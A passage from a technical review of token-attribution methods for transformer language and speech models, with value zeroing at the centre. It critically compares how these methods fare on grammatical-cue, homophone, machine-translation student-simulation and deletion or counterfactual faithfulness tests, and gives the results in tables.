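| Norms with residual | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Norms with residual and first normalization | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Gradient × input | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| DeepLift | 0.20 | 0.29 |
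| Value zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Value zeroing had the highest correlation in both conditions, but all the correlations are low, and DeepLift nearly matched it after fine-tuning. The gradient × input row is for input embeddings, so this test does not measure how well gradient × activation works at later layers.

The low values may say more about the measure than about the methods. With a single cue, one token should have a large blank-out effect and the rest little or none, so the order of the rest is mostly noise. Suppose a method always ranks the cue first, as blank-out does, and orders the remaining tokens at random. In a sentence of $n$ tokens, its expected rank correlation is

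$$\rho = \frac{3}{n + 1}$$

With ten tokens, a method that ranks the cue first and the other nine at random would get an average rank correlation of 0.27, about what value zeroing achieved. A method that ranks the cue last and the other nine in the correct order would get 0.45. Rank correlation over all tokens therefore gives little weight to the one token that decides the answer, and we can't tell from a correlation of 0.31 whether the method found that token.

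The sign of the scores adds to the problem. Blank-out gives a negative score to an attractor that pushes the model towards the wrong form, so the attractor ranks last. Value zeroing and norms have no negative scores and can rank the same token highly because it affects the masked position. The test counts this high rank as an error.

The gradient methods were at a different disadvantage because the researchers took the gradient of the correct word alone, while blank-out compares the correct word with the foil. In the "pictures" example, the gradient methods tended to highlight the attractor "hat". Yin and Neubig's contrastive scores, which subtract the foil, would have matched blank-out's comparison better.

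Blank-out and value zeroing both work by removal, which gives value zeroing a natural advantage over a method that estimates the effect of a small change. Both remove one token at a time, so they understate duplicated cues. This weakness can't show up in the BLiMP sentences because they have no second cue. Deletion also gives the model unusual inputs, an objection that applies to many tests of faithfulness.

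### Homophones in speech recognition

In their homophone study, Mohebbi and colleagues tested value zeroing on speech instead of text. To transcribe *Elle a perdu les livres* ("She lost the books"), for example, a speech recognizer has to rely on the determiner *les* to produce the silent *-s* of *livres*. They took 1,000 recordings from Common Voice, a public collection of recorded speech, on which all five of their models transcribed both cue and target correctly. The cue was a determiner for a noun in 720 recordings, a pronoun for a verb in 257, and a noun phrase for a verb in 23.

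Two of the models, XLSR-53 and XLSR-1, have only an encoder. The other three are sizes of Whisper, which also has a decoder. The researchers measured the cue's share of each score and compared trained models with copies with random weights. In XLSR-53, which has 24 layers, the share peaked at layers 10, 12 and 15, but it stayed low and even in the random copy. In the encoder of Whisper-medium, the share was little higher than in its random copy, except in a few layers near the top. The decoder relied strongly on the cue word it had already generated.

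The researchers checked this pattern with probes for number. Probe accuracy improved sharply in the middle layers of the XLSR models, especially at layer 10, and in Whisper-medium's encoder at layer 20, where the cue's share had also risen. In the Whisper decoders the probes were nearly perfect, but they also did very well on copies of the decoders with random weights. A decoder probe can recognize the written word itself, so its success is no evidence that the decoder used the context.

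The other check removed the cue from the input. For the encoder-only models, silencing the cue in the recording sharply lowered the probability of the correct spelling. For Whisper, silencing it made little difference, but blanking out the written cue in the decoder's input caused a large drop. Doing both caused about the same drop as blanking out the written cue alone.

This combined condition matters because the spoken and written cues duplicate each other. Silencing only the recording wouldn't have shown whether the model used the spoken cue, since the written cue could have made up for the loss. Removing both cues did about as much harm as removing only the written one, so the spoken cue added little.

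The homophone study is a stronger test of value zeroing than the correlations for BERT. The scores suggested that encoder-only models use the spoken cue and Whisper uses the written one, and removing the cues confirmed both. However, the study doesn't show that value zeroing is better than norms, because the two methods gave largely similar results. Value zeroing did give the cue a larger share in the trained decoder, while attention weights were nearly uniform. The comparison did not include gradient methods.

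### Several cues in one text

The biographies that Amirzadeh and colleagues used contain several cues to a person's gender. The test set has 1,435 texts, 287 for each number of cues from two to six. They analysed only the texts where the model got the final pronoun right. Before fine-tuning, BERT got it right in 86.6% of the test set and GPT-2 in 66.7%, so the GPT-2 results leave out about a third of the texts. Fine-tuning raised these figures to 97.8% for BERT and 77.9% for GPT-2.

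Value zeroing scored early cues higher in BERT and late cues higher in GPT-2. In BERT, cue information entered the masked position's representation from the middle layers onwards. The pre-trained model used the first two cues, while the fine-tuned model used mainly the first. In GPT-2, the late cues contributed from the early layers onwards, and most strongly near the top. Fine-tuning increased GPT-2's bias towards the last cue.

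The first cue in these texts is usually the person's first name, so BERT might have favoured names rather than early positions. To test this, the researchers removed the last name and replaced the first name with "he" or "she". After the change, BERT still favoured the first cue and GPT-2 still favoured late cues.

Norms showed the same pattern as value zeroing for BERT, but the researchers had no implementation of norms for GPT-2. Attention weights and attention rollout showed no clear pattern in either model. Value patching agreed with value zeroing except, as described earlier, for GPT-2 on texts with two cues. Such a disagreement would be hard to notice in sentences with a single cue, as in BLiMP, because most reasonable scores should find the same word.

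The study may still miss part of what BERT does with repeated cues. Hao and Linzen also tested sentences with a second cue, such as "The author that admires the teachers is happy", where "admires" also shows that the subject is singular. Reversing the encoded number at the subject's position no longer affected accuracy, and neither did reversing it at both "author" and "admires". Across all their sentences, accuracy was 91.7% without any reversal, and reversing number at every position in layer 8 raised the error rate to 84.6%. BERT had therefore spread the information to words that are not cues.

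If the same happens with gender, some of the relevant information reaches the masked pronoun from non-cue words. Amirzadeh and colleagues report the average score of these words as a baseline, but their total score can be large even when the average is small. If 40 non-cue words each had 1% of the score, their total would be 40%, twice the score of a first cue with 20%.

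## A test in machine translation that trains a student model on the scores

Translation has no single cue word to check a score against, because each output word can depend on several source words and on the words already translated. Nourbakhsh and colleagues therefore judge attribution maps by how much they improve another model's translations. They compute the maps from a trained translation model (the teacher) and feed them to an untrained one (the student). The study compares value zeroing and layer gradient × activation with six other methods.

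### Simulatability as a test of explanations

The design comes from research on simulatability, which is how well someone can predict a model's outputs with the help of its explanations. In the usual experiment, as *ConSim* (2025) describes it, a simulator (usually a person) first sees examples of the model's predictions, with or without explanations, and then predicts the model's outputs on new examples.

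*Evaluating Explanations* (2020) replaces the person with a student model. The student can use explanations of the teacher's predictions during training, but at test time it gets only the input. If $A$ is the share of test examples on which student and teacher agree, the value of the explanations is

$$A(\text{student trained with explanations}) - A(\text{student trained without})$$

*Learning to Scaffold* (2022) states the assumption behind this test, that good explanations should help a student simulate the teacher better than bad explanations or none.

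Nourbakhsh and colleagues change this design by giving the student a map at test time as well as in training. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) does the same with its explanations. The change matters because a map for a new sentence may contain information about the answer.

### From teacher to student

The teachers are Marian-MT, a small translation model with about 74 million parameters, and mBART, a multilingual model with 610 million. For each of three language pairs (German, French and Arabic into English), the researchers selected 220,000 sentence pairs. The procedure is:

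1. Give the teacher a source sentence and its human translation, and compute one score for every pair of source and target tokens.
2. Rescale the scores for each target token to run from 0 to 1.
3. Train a student with Marian-MT's architecture from scratch on the source sentences, translations and maps.
4. At test time, give the student a new source sentence and its map, and let it translate.

The measure is BLEU, which scores the output from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with the human translation. A second measure based on characters (chrF) rose and fell with BLEU.

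The student uses the map in its attention. Let $A$ be the query-key products before the softmax and $E$ the rescaled map. The researchers tried four ways to combine them:

$$A + E, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(A + E), \qquad A \odot E, \qquad E$$

These are addition, averaging, multiplication and replacement. Multiplication nearly always gave the highest BLEU and averaging usually the lowest.

The arithmetic of the softmax may explain this. Adding 1 to a query-key product multiplies that token's weight, relative to the others, by $e \approx 2.7$, so addition limits how much the map can change attention. Averaging lowers the limit to about 1.6. Multiplication has no such limit, and the student can learn how closely to follow the map through the size of its own products. For example, if those products are all 10, map values of 1 and 0 give products of 10 and 0, and the first token gets about 22,000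 times the weight of the second.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues describe multiplication as a gate in which values near zero suppress a connection, but this is true only when the products are positive. If two tokens have products of 2 and −3, and the map multiplies them by 1 and 0, the second product rises to 0 and its weight goes from 0.7% to 12%. A student that trains with the maps can avoid this by learning to keep its products positive.

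The main experiments inject the map into the encoder's self-attention, where it does not naturally fit. Encoder self-attention compares source positions with each other, while the map compares source tokens with target tokens. *Quantifying the Overlap* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and Schommer, 2025) uses the same kind of injection and pads the map with zeros to the encoder's size. If the teacher links source word 3 to target word 5, the padded map links source position 3 to source position 5, whatever word is there. The map therefore shows the student where in the translation each source word will end up, but not which source words belong together.

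### Results

These are the BLEU scores with multiplication in the encoder. Saliency is the gradient not multiplied by the input, and GradientSHAP averages gradients over noisy inputs and random baselines.

| Map | German, Marian-MT | German, mBART | French, Marian-MT | French, mBART | Arabic, Marian-MT | Arabic, mBART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 26.1 | 27.0 | 27.1 | 40.7 | 40.7 |
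| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 51.4 | 54.1 | 63.0 | 68.7 | 74.4 |
| Attention weights | 45.8 | 39.0 | 55.8 | 59.7 | 66.4 | 73.4 |
| Layer gradient × activation | 37.7 | 32.2 | 42.1 | 42.9 | 57.5 | 59.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 28.8 | 40.1 | 37.5 | 54.2 | 53.5 |
| DeepLift | 34.2 | 28.4 | 37.7 | 38.2 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| Saliency | 33.8 | 28.4 | 37.9 | 38.0 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Input × gradient | 33.7 | 28.2 | 37.6 | 37.5 | 54.1 | 53.7 |
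| GradientSHAP | 29.1 | 24.9 | 33.5 | 32.7 | 48.1 | 48.3 |

Value zeroing and attention weights were the top two methods in every column, and layer gradient × activation was always third. Injecting the maps into only four of the student's eight attention heads made little difference to the results.

As a check, the researchers also injected random maps and nearly diagonal ones, which link each source word to the target word at about the same position. For German, random maps lowered BLEU by 2.8 and diagonal maps by 4.2, with similar losses for French and Arabic. The gains therefore depend on what the maps contain, not just on adding numbers to the attention step.

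The replacement results show that the maps contain a lot of information. In this setup, the map replaces the attention that the student's encoder would otherwise learn. Map values run from 0 to 1, so the resulting attention is nearly flat. If one of 30 positions has a value of 1 and the rest have 0, that position gets less than 9% of the weight. Even so, a student given value zeroing maps from Marian-MT scored 41.9 BLEU on German, 16 points higher than a student that learned its own attention.

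### Cross-attention and the teacher's own output

Injecting the map into cross-attention mostly lowered the student's score, although cross-attention is the more natural place for it, since both the map and the cross-attention scores pair target tokens with source tokens. With multiplication on German, value zeroing scored 1.1 points below the student without a map and attention weights 0.2 below, while layer gradient × activation gained 2.8 points and integrated gradients 2.6. Replacing the student's cross-attention with the teacher's attention weights lowered the score by 10.1 points. The order changed again on Arabic, where, with multiplication, value zeroing gained about 2 points and layer gradient × activation lost more than 14.

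Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect that the student's own output causes the problem. The map's columns follow the human translation word by word. If the student generates a different word or adds one, the columns no longer match the text so far, and the fixed map prevents the student from recovering. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. The encoder avoids the problem because it processes the whole sentence before the student generates any output.

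The ranking of the methods therefore depends on where the student receives the map. That location cannot affect how well the map explains the teacher, so at least one of the two rankings must reflect something other than explanation quality.

Comparing the student with human translations also does not test whether it simulates the teacher, so the researchers ran a further experiment that replaced them with Marian-MT's own. They computed the maps for those translations and measured how closely the student reproduced them. Machine output is easier to predict, and the student without a map reached 54.6 on German. Attention weights raised this to 75.4, value zeroing to 74.2, layer gradient × activation to 70.0, integrated gradients to 67.3 and input × gradient to 66.5. The order was similar for French and Arabic.

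In one French comparison, input × gradient got 62.2 and saliency 73.4, although the two methods were within 1 point of each other in the other eight comparisons that used multiplication in all eight heads of the encoder. The 11-point gap between them looks more like chance variation in training than a difference between the maps. The tables give one figure per setting, without showing how much scores vary between repeated runs, so the 1 or 2 points that separate value zeroing from attention weights with Marian-MT maps don't establish which is better.

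### Why some maps help more than others

Nourbakhsh and colleagues offer two explanations for the ranking. The first is entropy, which is low when a few source tokens receive most of a target token's score and high when the score is spread out. Value zeroing, attention weights and layer gradient × activation had lower entropy than the other methods. The gradient maps had higher entropy in mBART than in Marian-MT, which the researchers attribute to gradients losing sharpness as they pass down through a deeper model. That explanation is consistent with the noise described earlier.

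Low entropy does not guarantee that a map helps the student. In mBART, attention weights give the highest score to the last source token for almost every target token, so their entropy is low but they carry little information about the translation. The German student scored below its baseline when it used these maps with addition, averaging or replacement. Multiplication raised its score to 39.0, probably because the student could amplify the small differences among the other tokens.

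The second explanation is that a student benefits most from maps that a transformer could have produced itself. To test this, the researchers trained another small transformer, the Attributor, to predict each method's map from a source sentence and its translation. They then measured what share of the three highest-scoring source tokens for each target token the Attributor predicted correctly. Across the eight methods, this share correlated with the student's BLEU at 0.88 to 0.97, depending on the language pair and on how the student combined the map with attention. Agreement over the whole distribution of scores correlated only weakly and inconsistently with BLEU.

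Each of these correlations is calculated from eight points, one per method. The methods are not independent, since five of them are gradient methods applied at the input embeddings. If they were, the 95% interval around 0.88 would run from about 0.46 to 0.98. The rank correlations were also lower, typically 0.65 to 0.85, which suggests that the high correlations are largely due to the gap between two strong methods and the rest.

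Even if the relation is real, it weakens the case for the test. If the student benefits from maps that a transformer can easily reproduce, attention-like maps will score well whether or not they describe the teacher correctly, and a faithful map with a complicated pattern would score badly. The Attributor also receives the translation as input, so its success shows that a map can be predicted from the sentence pair, as we would expect of a map that mainly encodes how the two sentences correspond.

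### Information about the answer

The maps can contain information about the translation that the student has to produce, because the teacher computes them with the human translation as input and the student receives them at test time. This includes the value zeroing maps. Their scores don't depend on which word the teacher predicts, but they come from decoder states computed from the preceding words of the translation.

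In one of the study's examples, the German sentence is *Ich dachte, dass es damit beendet wäre*, and the human translation is "I thought that would be the end of it." Without a map, the student produced "I thought it was finished." This is a sound translation, but its BLEU score is only 9.9 because it shares few word sequences with the human one. With a value zeroing map from Marian-MT, the student produced "I thought this might be the end of it" and scored 58.1. The German doesn't require a phrase with "end", since the verb *beendet* could just as well become "finished" or "over". But the map has one column for every token in the human translation, so if several neighbouring columns point to *beendet*, the student can infer that the translator used a phrase there.

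The size of the gains also suggests that the map narrows the choice of translation. A sentence usually has many acceptable translations, and the source alone doesn't show which one a particular translator chose, so a rise from 27.1 to 63.0 on French is hard to explain otherwise.

The random and diagonal maps don't rule this out, because they contain no information about the wording of the translation. A better control would be a map that contains such information but describes no model. *Quantifying the Overlap* includes one. In addition to maps from attention weights, value zeroing and saliency, Nourbakhsh and colleagues built maps from grammar alone. An entry was 1 if the source and target words had the same part of speech and 0 otherwise. They used a tagging tool for this and no translation model. The students trained on 200,000 sentence pairs, with multiplication in the encoder:

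| Language pair | No map | Saliency | Attention weights | Value zeroing | Matching parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French to English | 28.8 | 30.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 43.5 |
| Spanish to Italian | 29.1 | 29.1 | 36.7 | 38.4 | 40.6 |
| German to English | 16.9 | 16.7 | 22.4 | 23.7 | 21.1 |
| English to Danish | 13.9 | 15.4 | 38.7 | 26.4 | 21.9 |

For two of the four pairs, the part-of-speech maps helped more than either attention weights or value zeroing. These maps were made without a teacher, so they can't explain a teacher's behaviour. But they do contain information about the grammar of the translation. For example, if the fifth column marks every noun in the source, the fifth target word is a noun. A large gain in BLEU is therefore not evidence that a map describes the model it came from.

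The comparison is not entirely even, because the attribution maps in this earlier study kept only the highest-scoring target token for each source token, while a part-of-speech map can mark many. Parts of speech also do not account for everything value zeroing supplies. Saliency maps covered more of the part-of-speech matches than value zeroing did (25% against 15% for French), yet using them was barely better than using no map.

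Nourbakhsh and colleagues call the use of maps at test time an oracle setting, in which the explanation may depend on the correct answer. They say they chose it deliberately to compare methods in a controlled environment. They interpret BLEU scores as a relative ranking of the methods, not as a measure of how well the student would translate in normal use.

This defence addresses the concern that the scores are inflated, but the ranking is still in doubt. The ranking would be sound if every method's map revealed the same amount about the translation, but the amounts differ, and the ranking may reflect those differences. In an extreme case, a map that encoded the target words in its decimal places would rank first while explaining nothing. Using the teacher's own output as the target doesn't solve the problem, because the researchers then compute the map from the same output that the student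 has to predict.

A fairer test would withhold the maps at test time, as *Evaluating Explanations* does. *Quantifying the Overlap* proposes similar future work, in which students would learn the attribution patterns during training and no longer need them afterwards.

### Method and layer

The ranking of the gradient methods has a separate problem because layer gradient × activation used the last encoder layer, while the others used the input embeddings. Layer gradient × activation otherwise matches input × gradient, including the L2 norm, so the difference of 3.4 to 5.8 BLEU points between their rows in the table is the effect of the layer.

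Changing the method while staying at the embeddings had less effect. Apart from GradientSHAP, the other four methods differed by at most 2.5 points in any column, and usually by 1 point or less. The study is thus good evidence that, for this purpose, taking gradients at the last encoder layer works better than taking them at the embeddings. Integrated gradients and DeepLift might have gained as much from using that layer, so the study provides no evidence that layer gradient × activation is a better method than either of them.

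The same problem probably extends to the top two methods, value zeroing and attention weights. Their source-by-target maps have to come from cross-attention, which reads the encoder's final states. The three leading methods therefore all score those states, while the five trailing methods score the embeddings, so the difference in results between the two groups could be due to the layer as much as the method. Value zeroing and attention weights also average over all decoder layers, which layer gradient × activation does not.

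Value zeroing and attention weights score the same positions and use the same averaging, so comparing them better isolates the effect of the method. With Marian-MT, they performed about equally. With mBART, value zeroing did much better under addition (43.4 against 25.0 on German) and somewhat better under multiplication. We would expect this if the last source token attracts large attention weights but has a short value vector, as separator tokens do in BERT, because value zeroing would then correctly give that token a lower score. The researchers did not measure the value vectors, and the comparison still uses maps that reveal part of the answer, but the result is consistent with an advantage that follows from the method's definition.

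### Usefulness and faithfulness

Nourbakhsh and colleagues present the experiment on the teacher's own output as a test of faithfulness, but they describe its result more cautiously, as a proxy for how useful the maps are in simulating the teacher. The cautious description is better. As with the word-alignment test, the teacher may rely on source words that no translator would link to its output. A student with different weights may not benefit from a map that shows this, and may learn more from an ordinary word alignment that misdescribes the teacher.

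Other simulatability tests might also rank the methods differently. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compared two such tests on question-answering models. In one, a language model judge predicted the answers, and in the other, a student trained on the teacher's answers and explanations. When a fixed template turned attribution scores into sentences, the improvements in the two tests had weak or negative rank correlations. The tests agreed much better on explanations in which the model wrote out its reasoning. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) adds that language models acting as simulators can bypass the explanations. The translation study has some protection against this because it compares every student with one that had no map.

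Most of the limits that Nourbakhsh and colleagues state concern what they did not test. Extracting maps and retraining students takes a lot of computation, so they left out removal methods that need even more, such as ReAGent. They averaged attention weights over all layers and, among the gradient methods, tried a later layer only for layer gradient × activation. They call for a more systematic study of layers, and of which student layers and heads should receive the maps. They also tested only translation, where source and target words tend to correspond closely. Summaries and answers to questions lack this word-by-word correspondence, so a map that mainly encodes alignment might help much less there.

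## Tests on decoder-only language models by deletion and counterfactual text

The translation study evaluated attribution maps by how much they helped a second model. A more direct test is to remove the words with high attribution scores and see whether the original model's answer changes.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues defined the two standard measures in 2020. Let $r$ be the highest-scoring tokens in a text $x$, and $p$ the probability that the model gives to its original answer. Then

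$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output's probability after removing the tokens an attribution map ranks highest, and sufficiency is the drop after removing all the other tokens. A good map should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Suppose a model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.90 for a film review, 0.30 without the five top-ranked words, and 0.85 with only those five. Comprehensiveness is then 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.05.

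A map can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If a review contains both "superb" and "delightful", and either word is enough for the model to answer "Positive", a map that marks only "superb" has good sufficiency. Its comprehensiveness is poor, because "delightful" still supports the answer after "superb" is deleted.

The main objection to both measures is that deletion produces text unlike the model's training data. Deleting "acting" and "superb" from "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" leaves "The plot is thin but the is". If the model's answer then changes, the cause may be the lost evidence or the broken text. The objection is stronger for decoder-only models, which are trained on complete text, than for masked language models such as BERT, which are trained with placeholders like those in the blank-out test described earlier.

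Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how serious the problem is for Gemma-2b, a decoder-only model with about 2 billion parameters. They used one version fine-tuned for each classification task and one general instruction-tuned version. For each version, they computed how improbable the model found 200 original sentences and set a threshold that only the most improbable 1% exceeded. They then altered 10% to 50% of the tokens in each sentence, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and counted how many altered sentences exceeded the threshold. These are the results for gradient × input on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews:

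| Change to the top-scoring tokens | Above threshold, fine-tuned | Above threshold, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 1.1% | 83.8% |
| Replace them with an unknown-word placeholder | 1.6% | 100.0% |
| Replace them with a mask placeholder | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| Block attention to them | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Let another language model rewrite them | 0.8–2.4% | 1.5–5.2% |

The rates depend on the model's own probabilities, and fine-tuning can make a model less sensitive to odd text. The low rates for the fine-tuned model therefore don't mean that a sentence full of placeholders is natural.

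Deletion also damages the text more for some attribution methods than for others. In the instruction-tuned model, deleting the tokens chosen by gradient × input pushed 83.8% of sentences over the threshold, compared with 19.9% for tokens chosen by the L1 norm of the gradient (the sum of the absolute values of its entries). A method could therefore get a better comprehensiveness score because deleting the tokens it picks leaves stranger text.

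### Counterfactual text

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's solution is to rewrite the important words instead of deleting them. They trained three language models as editors by hiding 5% to 50% of the tokens in labelled sentences and teaching the editors to restore them. The test works as follows:

1. Hide the 10% of tokens with the highest attribution scores.
2. Ask an editor to fill the gaps so that the sentence fits the label that the tested model ranked second.
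3. If the tested model keeps its original label, hide another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

The score is the average percentage of tokens hidden, so lower is better. All the attribution methods used contrastive scores, which compare the predicted label with the alternative. The table gives averages over the three editors, with 200 examples per dataset. AG-News is a set of news articles in four categories. "Erasure" means zeroing one input embedding at a time.

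| Method | SST-2, fine-tuned | IMDb, fine-tuned | AG-News, fine-tuned | SST-2, instruction-tuned | IMDb, instruction-tuned | AG-News, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 45.0 | 43.2 | 44.7 | 44.6 | 45.8 | 43.1 |
| Gradient × input | 41.0 | 36.3 | 43.3 | 43.2 | 41.6 | 43.4 |
| L1 norm of the gradient | 33.5 | 30.6 | 44.0 | 41.2 | 42.8 | 44.5 |
| Erasure | 35.2 | 33.3 | 42.6 | 41.1 | 43.2 | 43.3 |
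| Integrated gradients | 45.1 | 43.4 | 44.8 | 44.7 | 43.5 | 43.2 |

Gradient × input beat random scores on both sentiment datasets, but the gradient alone did better in three of the four sentiment columns. Integrated gradients was within 0.2 points of random in five of the six columns, perhaps because the researchers used only five points on its path. For the instruction-tuned model on AG-News, no method consistently beat random.

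Even with natural text, this isn't a clean test of faithfulness, because an editor can reverse a prediction by changing a word that contributed little to it. In "The film is a delight", the article "a" hardly supports a positive verdict, but replacing it with "no" makes the verdict negative. The test therefore favours methods that find places where a change would matter. A gradient measures sensitivity to such changes, while gradient × input estimates what the current word contributes compared with a zero input. This difference could explain why the gradient alone did better, though the study didn't test that explanation.

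Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's results show that rankings of attribution methods from deletion can be unstable. They ranked the methods separately for each of seven ways of changing the text. All seven rankings correlated highly in the fine-tuned model, but only those from the three editors did in the instruction-tuned model. They did not test value zeroing, and they computed gradient × input only at the embeddings.

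### Controlling how much text remains

Another approach allows some damage to the text but keeps the amount equal across attribution methods. It builds on Soft-NS and Soft-NC, versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness that Zhao and Aletras proposed in 2023 and Zhao and Shan adapted to text generation in 2024. These measures zero whole token embeddings at random. If token $i$ has an attribution score $s_i$ between 0 and 1, the sufficiency test keeps its embedding with probability $s_i$, and the comprehensiveness test keeps it with probability $1 - s_i$.

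Let $\Delta_{\text{keep}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{remove}}$ be the resulting changes in the model's next-word distribution, and $\Delta_0$ the change when all embeddings are zero. The measure of change is the Hellinger distance, which compares the probabilities of every word in the vocabulary. Then

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}$$

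Higher results are better on both the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests. Huang and Chan point out that a method with higher average attribution scores keeps more words in the sufficiency test and removes more in the comprehensiveness test, which can improve both results without identifying the right words. On IMDb reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept 80 words on average, compared with 19 for input × gradient and 8 for value zeroing. Value zeroing's low count is expected, since cosine distance concentrates its scores on a few tokens. Random scores got a Soft-NS of 0.132, ahead of input × gradient at 0.086 and value zeroing at 0.032, which came last of eight methods.

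Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average reaches a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 keep 0.84 of four words on average. With $\alpha = 0.5$ they become 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which keep 1.2 words, so $\pi$ is 0.3. The order of the tokens stays the same. If one method's scores are the squares of another's, the two also get identical results, so the correction removes much of the effect of squaring in cosine distance.

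Huang and Chan repeat the test for 19 values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random samples each, and report the area under the resulting curve. They call the corrected measures π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC. On the same IMDb reviews, value zeroing rose from last to second of nine methods on π-Soft-NS, scoring 0.592 compared with 0.551 for random scores. The model and the attribution method were unchanged, so value zeroing had ranked last because of the number of words kept.

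The correction equalizes the amount of text, but Huang and Chan acknowledge that zeroed embeddings can still differ from anything the model normally receives. They also found that most methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ was above about 0.5. Either the model needs many words of context to do the task, or the methods put their top tokens in the wrong order, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

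### Rankings change with the test

Huang and Chan tested value zeroing in two decoder-only models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They used two sets of film reviews (IMDb and SST-2), yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ), questions about stories (TellMeWhy) and Wikipedia biographies (WikiBio). They also ran ordinary deletion and insertion tests on IMDb, SST-2 and BoolQ. Deletion removes 5% of the tokens at a time, highest scores first, and tracks how often the predicted label changes. Insertion adds tokens in the same order, so the original label should return quickly if the scores are good.

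The table gives averages over datasets, with each method's place among nine in brackets. Tied methods share the higher place.

| Test | Value zeroing, Llama | Input × gradient, Llama | Random, Llama | Value zeroing, Mistral | Input × gradient, Mistral | Random, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (higher is better) | 0.286 (1st) | 0.265 (5th) | 0.231 | 0.283 (2nd) | 0.260 (5th) | 0.238 |
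| Insertion (lower is better) | 0.150 (3rd) | 0.144 (2nd) | 0.213 | 0.162 (6th) | 0.143 (3rd) | 0.224 |
| π-Soft-NS (higher is better) | 0.495 (5th) | 0.504 (2nd) | 0.427 | 0.463 (3rd) | 0.467 (1st) | 0.365 |
| π-Soft-NC (higher is better) | 0.766 (8th) | 0.878 (3rd) | 0.779 | 0.516 (3rd) | 0.493 (8th) | 0.499 |

On Llama, value zeroing ranked first in the deletion test but eighth on π-Soft-NC, although both tests remove the tokens that a method scores as important. Much of this gap comes from BoolQ, which also distorted the comparison with frozen attention described earlier. Llama's π-Soft-NC scores were between 1.56 and 2.40 on BoolQ, while no method exceeded 0.82 on any other dataset. Without BoolQ, value zeroing ranks first on π-Soft-NC too.

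A Soft-NC above 1 means that removing part of the text changed the prediction more than removing all of it. This can happen when the model makes nearly the same prediction for blank text as for the original. $\Delta_0$ is then small, and dividing by it inflates the score.

The tests can disagree even on one dataset. For Mistral on SST-2, value zeroing ranked second in deletion (0.349, against 0.290 for random scores) but last of nine methods on π-Soft-NC (0.314), where random scores ranked first (0.466). This is possibly because π-Soft-NC includes changes in the probability of every word in the vocabulary, while deletion registers only changes of label. Damage that makes the model less likely to answer in the required format could therefore raise π-Soft-NC without reversing the predicted sentiment.

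The deletion and insertion results differ more clearly by task. On the two sentiment datasets, value zeroing beat input × gradient in all eight comparisons across both models and both tests. On BoolQ, input × gradient did better in all four. Its insertion score on Llama was 0.101, compared with 0.190 for value zeroing and 0.209 for random scores. The other gradient methods also beat value zeroing and attention weights on BoolQ. Gradients depend on the predicted answer, while value zeroing and attention weights don't. This may matter more when the answer depends on how a question relates to a passage, but the study doesn't isolate the effect of this difference.

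The two methods scored almost the same on a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B. On π-Soft-NS, value zeroing scored 0.593 and input × gradient 0.595. On π-Soft-NC, value zeroing scored 0.378, input × gradient 0.372, and random attributions 0.377.

These results also depend on how the researchers combined value zeroing's scores across layers, which they did not specify. They used Inseq's default settings and aggregated the scores into one map per text. Combining the layers differently could move value zeroing up or down in the rankings.

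### Comparisons that introduce a new method

Huang and Chan introduced their own method, Grad-ELLM, in the same study, and it had the best average π-Soft-NC on all three models. But for each dataset and model, they tuned the number of layers it combines on the same measures they then used to compare the methods. They ran value zeroing and most other baselines with default settings. On Llama, leaving out BoolQ also drops Grad-ELLM from first place to fourth.

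Jantsch and colleagues compared their method, Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP), with input × gradient but not with value zeroing. LTP starts with the output vector for the correct word and passes it backwards through a linearized version of the model. It then takes the dot product of the result with each input embedding. This makes it similar to input × gradient with a repaired backward pass. In the feed-forward network, for instance, it handles SiLU the same way LXT does.

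They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three datasets:

- Known 1000 contains factual statements for the model to complete. They kept only those that it completed correctly.
- SQuAD v2.0 asks questions about a passage. They kept questions with answers of one or two words.
- IMDb supplied 1,000 short film reviews of 200 to 500 characters.

The measure is the gap in remaining probability described earlier for attention rollout, with tokens deleted by zeroing their embeddings. For SQuAD and IMDb, the researchers zeroed only words in the passage or review and left the instructions intact. Higher is better:

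| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD v2.0 | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Input × gradient | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Attention weights, averaged over layers | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

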